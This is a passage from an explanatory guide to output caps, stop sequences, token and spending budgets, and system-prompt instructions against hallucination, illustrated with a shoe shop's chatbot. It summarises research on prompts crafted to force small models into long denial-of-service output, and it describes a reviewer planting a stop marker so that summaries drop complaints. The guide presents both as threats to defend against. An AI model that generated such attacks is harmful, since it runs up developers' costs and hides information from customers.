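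Discounts for repeated text reduce these bills. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists a price of $4 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.20 per million for tokens the server has stored from an earlier request.

### What a truncated answer loses

The cap is normally not in the model's input, so the model doesn't adjust its answer to fit. A lower cap only makes the server cut the answer off earlier.

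The end of an answer often contains something the reader needs. Suppose the shop's assistant writes that customers can return boots within 30 days of delivery, and the cap cuts the answer off just before "provided that you haven't worn them". Everything the customer reads is true, but someone who has worn the boots will think the shop will take them back. An answer that works through a calculation step by step usually puts the result last, so truncation can remove the only part the customer wanted.

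Truncation can also damage output meant for another program. In a format with brackets, such as JSON, the cut usually removes the closing brackets, and the receiving program reports an error. A plain list is riskier, because a list of 40 orders that stops after the 25th line looks like a complete list of 25. A cut inside a tool call leaves the call incomplete, and Anthropic tells developers to send the request again with a higher cap.

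A developer who wants short answers has to ask for them in the system prompt and set the cap well above the length of a good reply. The shop could record the lengths of a few hundred good replies and choose a cap that none of them reached. If good replies are normally 30 tokens long, a cap of 300 leaves plenty of room, and even a successful attack can lengthen any one reply only about tenfold.

### Treating truncation as failure

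Anthropic's server returns a truncated reply as a successful response, not as an error. A program that checks only for errors will therefore show the customer half an answer. The program has to read the stop reason as well, which takes a few lines of code:

```
finished = response.stop_reason in ("end_turn", "stop_sequence")

if finished and reply_text:
    show_to_customer(reply_text)
else:
    pass_to_colleague(question)
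```

This code lists the acceptable stop reasons and treats everything else as a failure. Listing the known failures and accepting the rest would let through any new kind of failure the provider adds later. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, already defines 15 stop reasons and allows for others. An assistant that uses tools would also need a branch for "tool_use", which means the model is waiting for a tool's result.

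The check for an empty reply is necessary because a normal stop reason doesn't guarantee an answer. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes returns "end_turn" with no content, typically after receiving a tool result.

Many chat windows stream the reply, showing text as it arrives. The stop reason arrives only near the end, after the customer has read the incomplete answer. The shop can avoid this by holding back the reply until the check has passed. With replies of about 30 tokens, the customer would hardly notice the delay. For longer texts, Anthropic suggests adding a notice that the response is incomplete. This is reasonable for a draft letter, but not for a returns policy that is missing its last condition.

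Software can also ask the model to continue from where it stopped. Anthropic's example does this with up to three requests of 4,096 tokens each, so the combined answer can reach 12,288 tokens. If the model was stuck in a loop, the developer may pay for more repeated text. A developer who adds automatic continuation should therefore limit the number of attempts and calculate the maximum cost from the combined token limit.

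### When reasoning uses up the allowance

On reasoning models, the cap counts reasoning tokens as well as the visible answer. If the reasoning reaches the cap, the response ends before the answer begins, and the developer still pays for the reasoning.

Suppose the shop moves its assistant to a reasoning model and keeps the cap of 300 tokens. Every answer needs 30 tokens, and the model first reasons for 150 tokens on nine questions out of ten and for 400 on the tenth. Nine customers get complete answers, and the tenth gets an empty reply with the stop reason "max_tokens". Harder questions are likely to need the most reasoning, so they would fail most often.

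On some models, the developer can't solve this by turning reasoning off. Claude Opus 5.5 returns an error if a developer tries to disable reasoning or give it a fixed number of tokens. Anthropic tells developers to adjust the reasoning effort and leave enough room under the cap. It also warns that Opus 5.5 tends to reason for longer than Opus 5 at the same effort setting, so a cap that worked on the older model may be too low for the newer one.

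Anthropic's *Task budgets* recommends a cap of at least 64,000 tokens at the two highest effort settings. At $20 per million output tokens, a 64,000-token response would cost $1.28, more than 200 times the 0.6 cents for a 300-token response. A 64,000-token cap still guarantees a maximum length, but it protects much less against an expensive reply.

### Effort settings and task budgets

Developers can also influence length with settings that guide the model but don't stop it:

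| Setting | What it covers | Who or what applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Output cap | All tokens generated in one response, including reasoning | The server, by ending the response |
| Reasoning effort | How thoroughly the model works at each step | The model |
| Task budget | Reasoning, tool calls, tool results and text during one agent turn | The model |

A task budget shows a Claude model how many tokens it has for a whole task. The server inserts a running countdown into the text, and the model uses it to decide what to do next and when to finish. This can avoid the sudden cutoff that an output cap can cause. For example, an agent reviewing a large program might report the problems it has found so far when the countdown shows that little of its budget remains.

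The countdown is closer to an instruction in the system prompt than to an output cap, because it works through the text that the model reads. Anthropic describes task budgets as "a soft hint, not a hard cap" and says Claude might exceed one when stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than finishing. It recommends setting an output cap as well, and its sample request has a task budget of 64,000 tokens and a cap of 128,000.

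A task budget is also a poor measure of cost, because it counts each piece of text once even if the software sends it many times. In Anthropic's example of a security review, an agent makes three requests, generating 15,000 tokens and receiving 4,000 tokens of tool results. The budget falls by 19,000 tokens, but the software sends about 20,820 tokens of input. The difference grows quickly with the number of calls. For the 200-call agent above, the budget would fall by about 300,000 tokens, but the software would send more than 30 million.

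A task budget doesn't limit a whole conversation either. Each new message from the user starts a new turn with a fresh budget, although the countdown currently still includes earlier history that remains in the context. The shop's assistant couldn't use a task budget because Claude Sonnet 4.6 doesn't support them and the minimum budget is 20,000 tokens. For an agent on a model that supports task budgets, Anthropic advises measuring how many tokens typical tasks use without a budget and starting with the level that 99 per cent of them stay below.

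### Attempts to force long output

An attacker may want a long response because it costs the developer money and keeps the server busy. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how far automated methods could prolong the output of small open models. The methods generated short pieces of text and used the model's responses to them, without access to its internal workings.

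In the main test, the researchers trained a small network to write text that would prolong the output of Llama-2-7B. They then ran it 1,000 times against each of four models, with a cap of 16,384 tokens:

| Model | Average tokens, no attack | Average tokens, attack | Runs that reached the cap, no attack | Runs that reached the cap, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 2,687 | 11,061 | 2.3% | 46.0% |
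| Llama-2-7B | 1,477 | 8,342 | 0.2% | 28.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,671 | 3,113 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 369 | 2,055 | 0% | 0% |

The attack also worked on models it was not trained against, and Phi-3-mini wrote the longest replies. Its average response time rose from 49 to 220 seconds. The attack may lengthen replies more than the table shows, because the cap cut off nearly half of Phi-3-mini's replies under attack.

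The attack made Llama-2-13B-chat's replies 5.6 times as long on average, the same factor as for Llama-2-7B. Manu and colleagues describe the 13B model as comparatively robust because it never reached the cap, but it stayed further from the cap mainly because its ordinary replies were much shorter. A developer who pays by the token would still pay more than five times as much for its output.

A lower cap would have prevented most of this. A cap of 1,000 tokens would have limited every reply from Phi-3-mini to less than a tenth of its average length under attack. The attack could still have caused more replies to reach the cap and be truncated.

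The researchers also tested a simpler method, which searches for effective text by trial and selection. It raised Phi-3-mini's average output to about 5,700 tokens, compared with about 3,900 for explicit requests for endless text and 1,100 for ordinary instructions. They conclude that this method beat every alternative on all three models, but their own figures show that a few random words did slightly better on average for DeepSeek-Coder-7B.

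These models were small, most were several generations old, and some had not been trained to answer questions in a chat. The researchers did not test the largest commercial models or the safeguards that providers place around them, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed against Gemini 3.6 Flash or Claude Opus 5.5. A cap would limit the length of those models' output too, because it doesn't depend on how well a model resists the attack.

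### A length limit that adapts to the user

A provider has a harder problem than the shop, since one fixed cap has to suit both people who want a sentence and people who want a long report. *PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that restricts suspicious users more than others. It compares each request's running time, memory use, processor load and text length with those of ordinary requests. Users whose requests look like attacks lose reputation points, and the server handles requests from users with higher scores first.

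The score also sets a soft limit on output:

`L = L_min + (S / S_0) × (L_max − L_min)`

Here L is the user's soft limit, S is their current score, and S_0 is every new user's starting score. L_max is the longest output the system allows, and L_min is twice the average length of an ordinary reply. If L_max is 4,000 tokens and L_min is 500, a new user has a soft limit of 4,000 tokens, and a user who has lost half their points has a limit of 2,250.

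When a reply passes the soft limit, the software raises the logit of the end-of-sequence token rather than cutting the reply off, so the model becomes increasingly likely to finish. The increase is larger if the reply is repeating itself. The system-wide maximum still applies to replies that continue anyway.

Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on six open models against three kinds of attack. In most conditions, the server completed ordinary users' requests at more than four times the rate of a server that handled requests in order of arrival. Total processing time fell by nearly half. The completion rate across all requests rose 2.6-fold for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but only 1.2-fold for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

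With no attack under way, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed ordinary requests 40 per cent more slowly under the defence than when it handled them in order of arrival. The researchers describe performance without an attack as comparable. That is fair for the other five models, which were either faster or at most about 5 per cent slower.

All of these results come from simulations on local servers, with ten users in the main tests. A real attacker could open new accounts, each starting with a full score and the longest soft limit. The method also needs control of the request queue and the model's logits, so it suits providers and people who run their own models, but the shop can't add it to a commercial API.

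### Consumption that the cap misses

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes lists of common software risks, treats long output as part of a larger problem. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* entry covers any application that lets users run a model excessively and without control. This risk ranked tenth on the 2025 list and, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, sixth in the 2026 revision. None of the 15 countermeasures in the 2025 entry is specifically an output cap, though several limit the size of inputs, the number of requests, or the time and actions a task can take.

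A long input can cost much more than a capped reply. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts about a million tokens of context, and an input of that size costs about $1.50 at Google's price. A 300-token reply costs less than a quarter of a cent. The shop's software should reject very long messages before they reach the model. It should also limit the length of conversations, because it resends the earlier messages with each new one.

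Large numbers of short requests can also be expensive. A script that sent ten messages a second for a day would produce 864,000 replies. At 300 tokens each, their output would cost $1,944, even though every reply stayed within the cap. OWASP calls this kind of attack "denial of wallet" because the attacker exploits pay-per-use pricing.

An agent can run up the same kind of bill without an attacker. It may keep searching for one more source or retrying a step that always fails, and a server that counts only the tokens in each response won't detect the problem.

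### Limits on turns, requests and spending

A turn limit ends an agent's run after a set number of calls to the model. Developers have to check that one is in place, because simple code often leaves it out. Anthropic's basic example of a tool loop has no limit and runs until the model stops calling tools. When Anthropic's server runs the tools, it pauses after ten rounds by default, but the developer's software can send a request to continue. Another example in the same guide allows at most five such requests, or about 50 rounds.

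Strands Agents lets developers limit a run's turns, output tokens and total tokens, with a separate stop reason for each limit. The program can therefore distinguish a reply that was too long from an agent that took too many steps. Docker's *Budget* describes similar limits on money, tokens and working time in its agent software. None of these limits applies unless the developer sets it.

A rate limit restricts how many requests one user can make in a given period. If the shop allowed each account 20 messages an hour, an account could get at most 480 replies a day, and their output would cost at most $1.08. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could still cost the shop up to $1,080 a day, so the limit works best when new accounts are hard to create.

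Providers set rate limits too, but these usually apply to the developer's whole account. If the shop had no limits of its own, one abusive customer could use up the allowance, and the provider would then reject other customers' messages. Anthropic says that requests refused by Claude Opus 5.5's safety filters still count towards the rate limit.

A spending limit applies even to overspending from causes the developer didn't foresee, because it counts money regardless of how the system spent it. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates such a limit for a single agent session on Anthropic's platform. The agent had a budget of 10 cents to research a market and write a brief. It stopped at 12 cents, after 11 tool calls and before writing anything. When Avilla raised the limit to $5, the agent resumed where it had paused and finished the brief for a total of $1.83.

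The session overspent because the platform checks the budget only between calls to the model, so the call that crosses the limit still finishes. An output cap sets a known maximum for the excess. If the last call to Claude Opus 5.5 had 100,000 input tokens at the ordinary price and an output cap of 64,000 tokens, it could add at most $1.68 to the bill.

A session budget doesn't limit the total cost of many sessions, so developers also need a limit on the whole account. Anthropic's *Set a spend limit* describes a monthly one for Claude Tag, a service that lets teams use Claude in Slack channels. Such a limit protects the developer's money, but if an attacker used up the shop's monthly allowance on the third day, customers would have no assistant for the rest of the month. A daily limit would shorten the interruption, and limits on each customer would make it less likely. OWASP also recommends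 designing systems to keep partly working under heavy load. For example, the shop could show a stored page about returns whenever the assistant is unavailable.

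## What do stop sequences prevent?

A stop sequence prevents a reply from continuing past a string the developer chose. It is most useful when the text after that string should come from somewhere else, such as a database or the customer. The server looks for an exact match, so the reply continues if the model writes the string slightly differently. Stop sequences are a poor way to filter content, and several newer OpenAI models don't accept them.

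### How the server finds a match

The server compares characters, not tokens, as Google Cloud's *GenerationConfig* makes clear, so a match can span several tokens. The shoe shop's marker, [END], might consist of the three tokens "[", "END" and "]".

A stop sequence can match text that begins in the middle of a token. In OpenAI's example, a model is about to write "Hello world", the stop sequence is "world", and the developer gets back "Hello". In many vocabularies " world" is a single token that includes the space, so the server has to split that token's text.

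Streaming makes the search for a stop sequence harder, because the server can't take back text it has already sent. It therefore has to hold back any ending that could be the start of a stop sequence. If the stop sequence is "[END]" and the reply so far ends in "[", the server holds back the "[" until more text arrives. It releases the text if "size 9]" follows, but discards the marker and stops if "END]" follows. Since "[END]" has five characters, the server never needs to hold back more than four.

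OpenAI and Google leave the stop sequence out of the returned text. Some other services let the developer choose, and Poolside's *Create chat completion* documents a setting that includes it. Software that continues the text after a stop needs to account for this difference, or it may write the stop sequence twice or not at all.

### Invented tool results

Suppose that the shop's assistant can look up orders, and that the developer has described the procedure to the model in plain text. The model should write a thought, an action and the action's input, and then an observation should follow with the result. When a customer asks about order 4527, the text could develop like this:

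| Label | Text | Where it should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Thought: | I need the status of this order | The model |
| Action: | look_up_order | The model |
| Action Input: | 4527 | The model |
| Observation: | Dispatched on Tuesday | The shop's database |

The model has no access to the database while it generates text. But the format calls for an observation after the input, so the model will most likely write "Observation:" next, followed by a plausible status. Without a stop sequence, it can invent the dispatch date and then use it to answer the customer. Lowering the temperature doesn't help, because that makes the most likely continuation even more likely.

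If "Observation:" is a stop sequence, the server ends the reply as soon as the model writes that label. The developer's software then runs the real look-up, adds the label and the result to the text, and sends it all back to the model. Any status the model gives the customer should now come from the database, although the model could still misreport it.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced this format in *ReAct* (2022), which combined written reasoning with actions such as searching Wikipedia. They gave PaLM-540B, a Google model, three or six handwritten examples of complete solutions, depending on the set of questions. Because the examples included the observations, a model that imitates them will tend to write its own observations. *ReAct 论文注解*, a Chinese commentary on the paper, shows a loop that prevents this by stopping generation at a line break followed by "Observation" and the current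 step number.

Yao and colleagues manually checked 50 wrong answers from ReAct and 50 from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons without looking anything up. Hallucination caused none of the ReAct failures and 56 per cent of the chain-of-thought failures. This comparison measures the benefit of consulting Wikipedia, not the benefit of the stop sequence. ReAct answered slightly fewer questions correctly, 27.4 per cent against 29.4 per cent, because it made more reasoning errors and some searches found nothing useful.

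No controlled study appears to have measured how much stop sequences themselves reduce hallucination. The case for them here rests on how they work, since the server discards whatever would have followed the label. A developer could measure the effect by running the same agent on a hundred orders with and without the stop sequence and counting the invented statuses.

The *create_react_agent* function in LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, adds "Observation:" as a stop sequence by default to avoid hallucination. Developers can switch it off for models that don't support stop sequences.

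### Structured tool calls

LangChain now describes that function as older and not well suited to production. Current models usually call tools in a structured part of the reply, separate from the ordinary text. On Anthropic's interface, the reply ends with the call, and the developer's software returns the result in a separate block. The boundary between call and result no longer depends on the model writing a particular word.

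Structured calls don't always prevent models from making things up. A model can skip the look-up and tell the customer the order is on its way, or call the right tool with the wrong input. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that models may make up parameters the developer never defined, and tells developers to check the arguments before running anything.

### Invented customer messages

A model can invent the customer's side of a conversation. This happens mainly when a developer sends a model without chat training the whole conversation as one piece of plain text, with labels such as "Customer:" and "Assistant:". Once the assistant has answered, the most likely next line is another question from the customer, so the model writes one, answers it, and may continue for several more rounds.

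A stop sequence at "Customer:" ends the reply before the model invents the customer's next question. Chat models rarely need it, because they are trained to end their turn and normally do. It is still useful for developers who run an open-weight model without that training.

### Missed stops

The comparison is literal. Google Cloud notes that its stop sequences are case-sensitive, for example. With "Observation:" as the string, small differences decide whether an invented result gets through:

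| Text in the reply | Does generation stop? |
|---|---|
| Observation: dispatched on Tuesday | Yes |
| observation: dispatched on Tuesday | No |
| Observation : dispatched on Tuesday | No |
| Result: dispatched on Tuesday | No |

The chance of at least one missed stop grows over a long task, just as the chance of getting a harmful answer grows with repeated attempts. If a model writes the exact stop sequence 98 per cent of the time, it has an 18 per cent chance of missing at least one stop in ten independent tool calls.

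Developers can list several variants of a stop sequence. LangChain's *_stop()* registers two, one with a line break before the label and one with a line break and a tab. No list can cover every synonym, so the software should also check the model's replies. In the order example, it could reject any reply that contains text after the action's input.

The effect of a missed stop sequence depends on its purpose. If the shop's assistant omits [END], it will normally still produce its end-of-sequence token, and the customer gets a complete answer. If an agent writes "Result:" instead of "Observation:", generation continues and the customer may get a false dispatch date.

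Stop sequences are also weak protection against runaway generation, because they fail if the chosen text never appears, and the developer would have to know in advance what text a loop will contain. If a shop's assistant repeated its offer of further help forty times, the shop could use that offer as a stop sequence, but this would remove the first offer along with the repeats. An output cap doesn't require the developer to predict the text.

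### False stops

A stop sequence can cut off a good answer that happens to contain it. Prompt Engineering Guide's *LLM Settings* suggests using "11" as a stop sequence to limit a list to ten items. If a model were writing a list for a shoe shop, this would end the list at the first mention of a size 11 boot, a price of £110 or an order number containing "11".

A more specific string generally causes fewer false stops but more missed ones. For example, a line break followed by "11." would match the eleventh item and little else, but it would fail if the model wrote "11)" or used bullet points. Before choosing a string, the shop could search a few hundred past replies for it, which takes a minute.

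False stops can be hard to detect afterwards. In tests that a developer posted in *Does o1-mini officially support the "stop" parameter?*, OpenAI's interface reported "stop" both when a match removed the end of a reply and when the reply finished by itself. Anthropic's interface reports "stop_sequence" for a match and identifies the matched string in a second field. A developer who uses [END] to mark finished answers and "Customer:" to catch invented questions can therefore tell which string stopped the reply, but can't tell from these fields whether [END] appeared in the wrong place.

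### Stops that a user can trigger

The server searches only the model's output for the stop sequence, so a customer who types [END] doesn't directly stop the reply. But if the customer gets the assistant to repeat [END], the reply ends there, which usually harms only that customer.

An early stop is more serious when one person's text cuts short what others read. Suppose the shop's assistant summarises product reviews, and a reviewer has put the marker in a favourable one. If the model quotes the marker, the summary stops there and leaves out any complaints that would have followed. The shop's software can remove the marker from reviews and messages before the model reads them. It can also use a long random marker that outsiders are unlikely to guess, but the marker has to appear in the system prompt, which the model may reveal.

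### Why a stop sequence is a poor content filter

The developer might try to prevent false promises about postage by adding "free returns" as a stop sequence. If the model starts to write "Yes, we offer free returns", the customer sees "Yes, we offer", which is still misleading. If the model writes that sending boots back costs nothing, the server finds no match and the customer sees the whole false statement. The server also cuts off a correct reply, that the shop does not offer free returns but can pass the question to a colleague, before the part the customer needs.

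Stop sequences have the same weaknesses against harmful content. A forbidden word may come at the end of a dangerous explanation, after the model has generated the rest and a streaming service has displayed it. The word may also never appear, because the model can give the same explanation in other words or another language. A long list of forbidden terms wouldn't fit either, because few stop sequences are allowed, with a maximum of four on OpenAI's interface.

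A better filter checks the complete reply before the customer sees it. OpenAI's interface has a separate moderation setting that runs a second model on the request and the reply and can either score or block them. That model can make mistakes, but unlike a stop sequence, it isn't limited to matching characters.

### Which models accept stop sequences

Support varies by provider, model and interface:

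| Interface | Maximum number of strings | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Example uses two | Documented with Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Google | Five | Google Cloud's example uses Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| OpenAI, Chat Completions | Four | Depends on the model |
| OpenAI, Responses | None | No such setting |

Google's maximum number of stop sequences is uncertain. Its documentation gives a maximum of five, but an error message quoted in *Gemini API error with empty stopSequences value*, a bug report for the website software Drupal, gives a range of 1 to 16. The two figures may apply to different Google services.

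OpenAI's documentation does not list every model that rejects stop sequences. Its reference for Chat Completions, the older of the two interfaces, names only o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that OpenAI scheduled for shutdown by December 2026. But a developer reports in *Does gpt 5.4 not support "stop" sequences with the chat.completions api?* that GPT-5.4 returns an error for the setting, while the older GPT-4o accepts it. Another reports in *Stop sequence doesn't work with gpt-5.1-chat-latest* that a GPT-5.1 chat model rejected stop sequences that its predecessor had accepted.

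The newer Responses interface rejects the `stop` field as unknown. A forum thread, *Does Responses API support `stop` parameter or not?*, quotes the error and notes that an OpenAI help page had suggested the field was supported. One person replied with sample code that used the field, but the code also failed, and they later said the answer came from GPT-5.5.

According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and both GPT-6.2 models can call tools only through the Responses interface. An agent that uses OpenAI's tool calls on these models therefore can't also use stop sequences. It needs them less, because the structured call already marks where the real result belongs.

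### Markers in hidden reasoning

Reasoning models create another kind of false stop. If the system prompt tells the model to write [END] after its answer, the model may mention [END] while planning it. A server that searches the reasoning tokens would then stop before the visible reply begins. A developer in *I'm getting "400 Unsupported parameter* suggests this as a reason for OpenAI to drop the stop-sequence setting, but OpenAI has not confirmed it there.

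A developer tested OpenAI's early reasoning models by asking for the word "Testing!" and setting the exclamation mark as the stop sequence. o1 and o3-mini returned "Testing", but o1-mini returned a server error. When the developer changed the stop sequence to "@@@", which the model was unlikely to write while reasoning, o1-mini answered normally. This suggests that the exclamation mark may have stopped o1-mini during its reasoning, but the error message did not mention reasoning and the developer made very few requests.

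Anthropic's guide to stop reasons doesn't specify whether the search for stop sequences includes the model's reasoning. Developers can't find out by reading the reasoning, because Anthropic returns at most a summary of it. They can test this by sending a few dozen typical questions and counting the empty replies whose stop reason is "stop_sequence".

Developers can also detect stop sequences in their own software. *Feature request*, by jacoblee93, describes streaming the reply, searching the accumulated text and cancelling the request when the sequence appears. This works on models that reject the stop-sequence setting, and a marker in hidden reasoning can't trigger it because the software searches only the visible text. The model may generate a few more tokens before the cancellation takes effect, so the software has to discard anything that arrives after the match.

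## Can instructions in the system prompt reduce hallucination?

An instruction in the system prompt can prevent many false answers, but not reliably all of them. In a 2025 study of medical questions that each contained an invented detail, a one-line warning in the prompt reduced GPT-4o's error rate from 53 to 23 per cent. Instructions can also make a model decline questions it would have got right. If the model lacks the facts, giving it a document that contains them helps more than telling it to be careful.

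### Three kinds of instruction

The shoe shop's system prompt contains two common instructions against hallucination. "Use only the policy below" is a grounding instruction, which limits the model to supplied text. "If it does not cover the question, say so" is an abstention instruction, which gives the model an alternative to guessing. The developer could add a scope instruction, such as "Discuss only orders and returns."

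| Instruction | How it could prevent a false answer | What the model has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the supplied text | The model reads the answer instead of recalling it from training | Whether the text supports the answer |
| Say when the answer is unknown | Declining becomes more likely than guessing | Whether its own answer is likely to be right |
| Stay within a stated subject | The model declines questions it has no material for | What the question is about |

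A scope instruction is the simplest of the three for the model to follow, because the subject of a question is usually easy to recognise. It is also the crudest. Return postage falls within the subject of returns, so the instruction doesn't stop the assistant from inventing a policy on it. But it does stop the assistant from telling a customer how to clean suede boots, which the model could probably have explained well.

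Abstention is hardest when the model has no document, because it then has to judge how reliable its own recall is. A grounding instruction, which tells the model to answer only from a supplied document, makes abstention easier. If a customer asks whether a shop offers free return postage, for example, the model only has to check whether a short policy mentions it.

### How an instruction changes the probabilities

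Suppose a customer asks about return postage and only two openings are in contention. One begins a false promise of free returns, and the other begins a statement that the policy doesn't cover postage. Without an abstention instruction, the false opening's logit is 2 points higher. This table shows the chance that the assistant correctly declines, depending on how far the instruction raises the other opening's logit:

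| Increase in logit | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 73% | 99.3% |

An instruction that adds only 1 point is almost useless at a temperature of 0.2, because the false opening still ranks first. If the instruction adds 3 points, the correct opening ranks first and the low temperature makes the correct reply nearly certain.

The same instruction can also suppress correct answers. Suppose a customer asks about the return period, and the right answer scores 4 points higher than the declining reply. If the instruction adds 3 points to the declining reply, the lead shrinks to 1. At a temperature of 1, the share of customers who don't get their answer then rises from 2 to 27 per cent. To avoid this, the model has to respond to the instruction more strongly when the answer is missing than when it is present, so it needs some internal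 signal that distinguishes the two cases.

### Why training rewards guessing

Models don't always follow an instruction to abstain, even a clear one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned a particular date can't tell it from a plausible false one. Kalai and colleagues prove a link between this inability and the errors a model writes:

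`error rate ≥ 2 × m − V/E − d`

Here m is the model's error rate at sorting statements into true and false, when half of the test statements are true and half are randomly chosen errors. V is the number of valid statements, E the number of plausible errors, and d measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated. For birthdays, V/E is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If d is also close to zero and the model misclassifies 10 per cent of the statements, at least about 20 per cent of what it writes will be wrong.

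Kalai and colleagues also link hallucination to facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once, they expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday questions after pretraining. These results don't make hallucination inevitable, because a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no such errors, though it would imitate the training text poorly.

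The second stage, post-training, is meant to turn the model into a useful assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that it preserves guessing because developers want high scores on tests that reward it. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, even a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right is worth making. Of ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

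The claim about scoring follows from simple arithmetic. It is harder to establish how much these tests shape the training of any particular model, because companies publish little about it. If Kalai and colleagues are right, a developer's instruction to abstain has to overcome a habit of guessing that training has rewarded.

### The confidence rule

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scores and telling the model about the change. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has probability c of being right, its expected score is:

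`expected score = c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t)`

Multiplying by 1 − t reduces this to c − t, so answering beats abstaining only when c is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) The expected scores for three levels of confidence are:

| Threshold | Penalty | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
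|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A developer can calculate a threshold from costs. Suppose a correct answer saves the shop £1 compared with passing the customer to a colleague, and a false promise costs £5. The penalty is then 5, and the threshold is 5/6, or about 83 per cent.

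The rule works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose the model assigns 80 per cent confidence to its answers to a certain kind of question, but only 60 per cent of them are right. At a threshold of 0.75 it will answer, because 80 per cent accuracy would gain an average of 0.2 points per question, but it will lose an average of 0.6.

Kalai and colleagues designed the rule mainly for grading models and leave open whether existing models follow it. The shop could test this by asking the assistant a few hundred questions with known answers at several thresholds. As the threshold rises, the assistant should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of those it answers right. If neither changes, the number in the prompt has no effect.

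### Tests of abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer definitively. Some of these rest on false premises, some have no known answer, and others omit necessary information. For example, one asks for a dog's dose of a drug prescribed in milligrams per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. The researchers also made unanswerable versions of standard mathematics and science problems by deleting the information that comes before the final question.

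The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Expressing uncertainty or pointing out missing information counted as abstaining. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger Llama models did barely better than smaller ones, across a range of 8 to 405 billion parameters. Another model judged whether each reply abstained, and its judgements matched human labels on 88 per cent of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

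Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from and found that reasoning training lowered abstention by 24 per cent on average. Their reasoning often contained doubts, but the final answer was definite anyway. Giving one of the models more reasoning tokens improved its accuracy on answerable problems but did not improve its abstention on unanswerable ones, and sometimes worsened it. It is therefore doubtful that raising the reasoning effort would help with questions that the shop's policy doesn't cover.

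Another of their comparisons, between training stages of the Tülu 3 models, supports Kalai and colleagues' account of post-training. The models abstained less after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

Kirichenko and colleagues then tried a system prompt describing when a model should abstain. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, without a significant loss of precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate). This is the most direct evidence here that an abstention instruction works.

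Stable precision doesn't mean that the instruction costs no correct answers, though. Suppose 1,000 customers write to the shop and the policy covers 900 of their questions:

| | Uncovered questions declined | Covered questions declined | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 60 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 86% |
| With the instruction | 90 of 100 | 15 of 900 | 86% |

The instruction prevents up to 30 false answers and loses up to 5 correct ones, although precision stays the same. It helps overall if a false answer does five times as much harm as a correct one does good. A developer should count both the false answers prevented and the correct answers lost, because a prompt that made the assistant decline everything would prevent every false answer but lose every correct one.

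Researchers disagree about why models fail to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a system prompt can fix what they see as an inability to reason about uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models do register internally whether a problem is solvable, but fail to abstain when it isn't. If so, the models have a signal they could use to abstain, at least on some problems, but that doesn't show that a written instruction can make them use it. The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may abstain more reliably.

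### False details in the question

A false detail in a question can also mislead a model. In 2025, Omar, Sorin and colleagues, most of them at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, tested six models on such medical questions. According to BlackDoctor's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by False Medical Info*, they wrote 300 queries, each with one fabricated detail, such as a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin". One model's reply described the nonexistent Helkand Disease as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea.

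Without a warning, the models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in 50 to 82.7 per cent of cases (Medical Economics, 2025). A cautionary prompt reduced GPT-4o's rate from 53 to 23 per cent.

The test can't measure how many correct answers the warning prevented. Every query contained an invention, so a model that flagged every unfamiliar term as suspect would have scored perfectly. In a hospital, the same model might label a rare but genuine medical test as nonexistent when a doctor asks about it. A fairer test would mix invented details with real but obscure ones and count both kinds of mistake.

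The shop could face a similar problem if a customer asked how to claim the free postage that comes with a "Gold Sole card", which doesn't exist. Its assistant is better placed to catch the error than a medical model working from memory, because it can compare the claim with the shop's policy. The developer could add an instruction to check any offer a customer mentions against the policy before discussing it.

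### An industrial comparison

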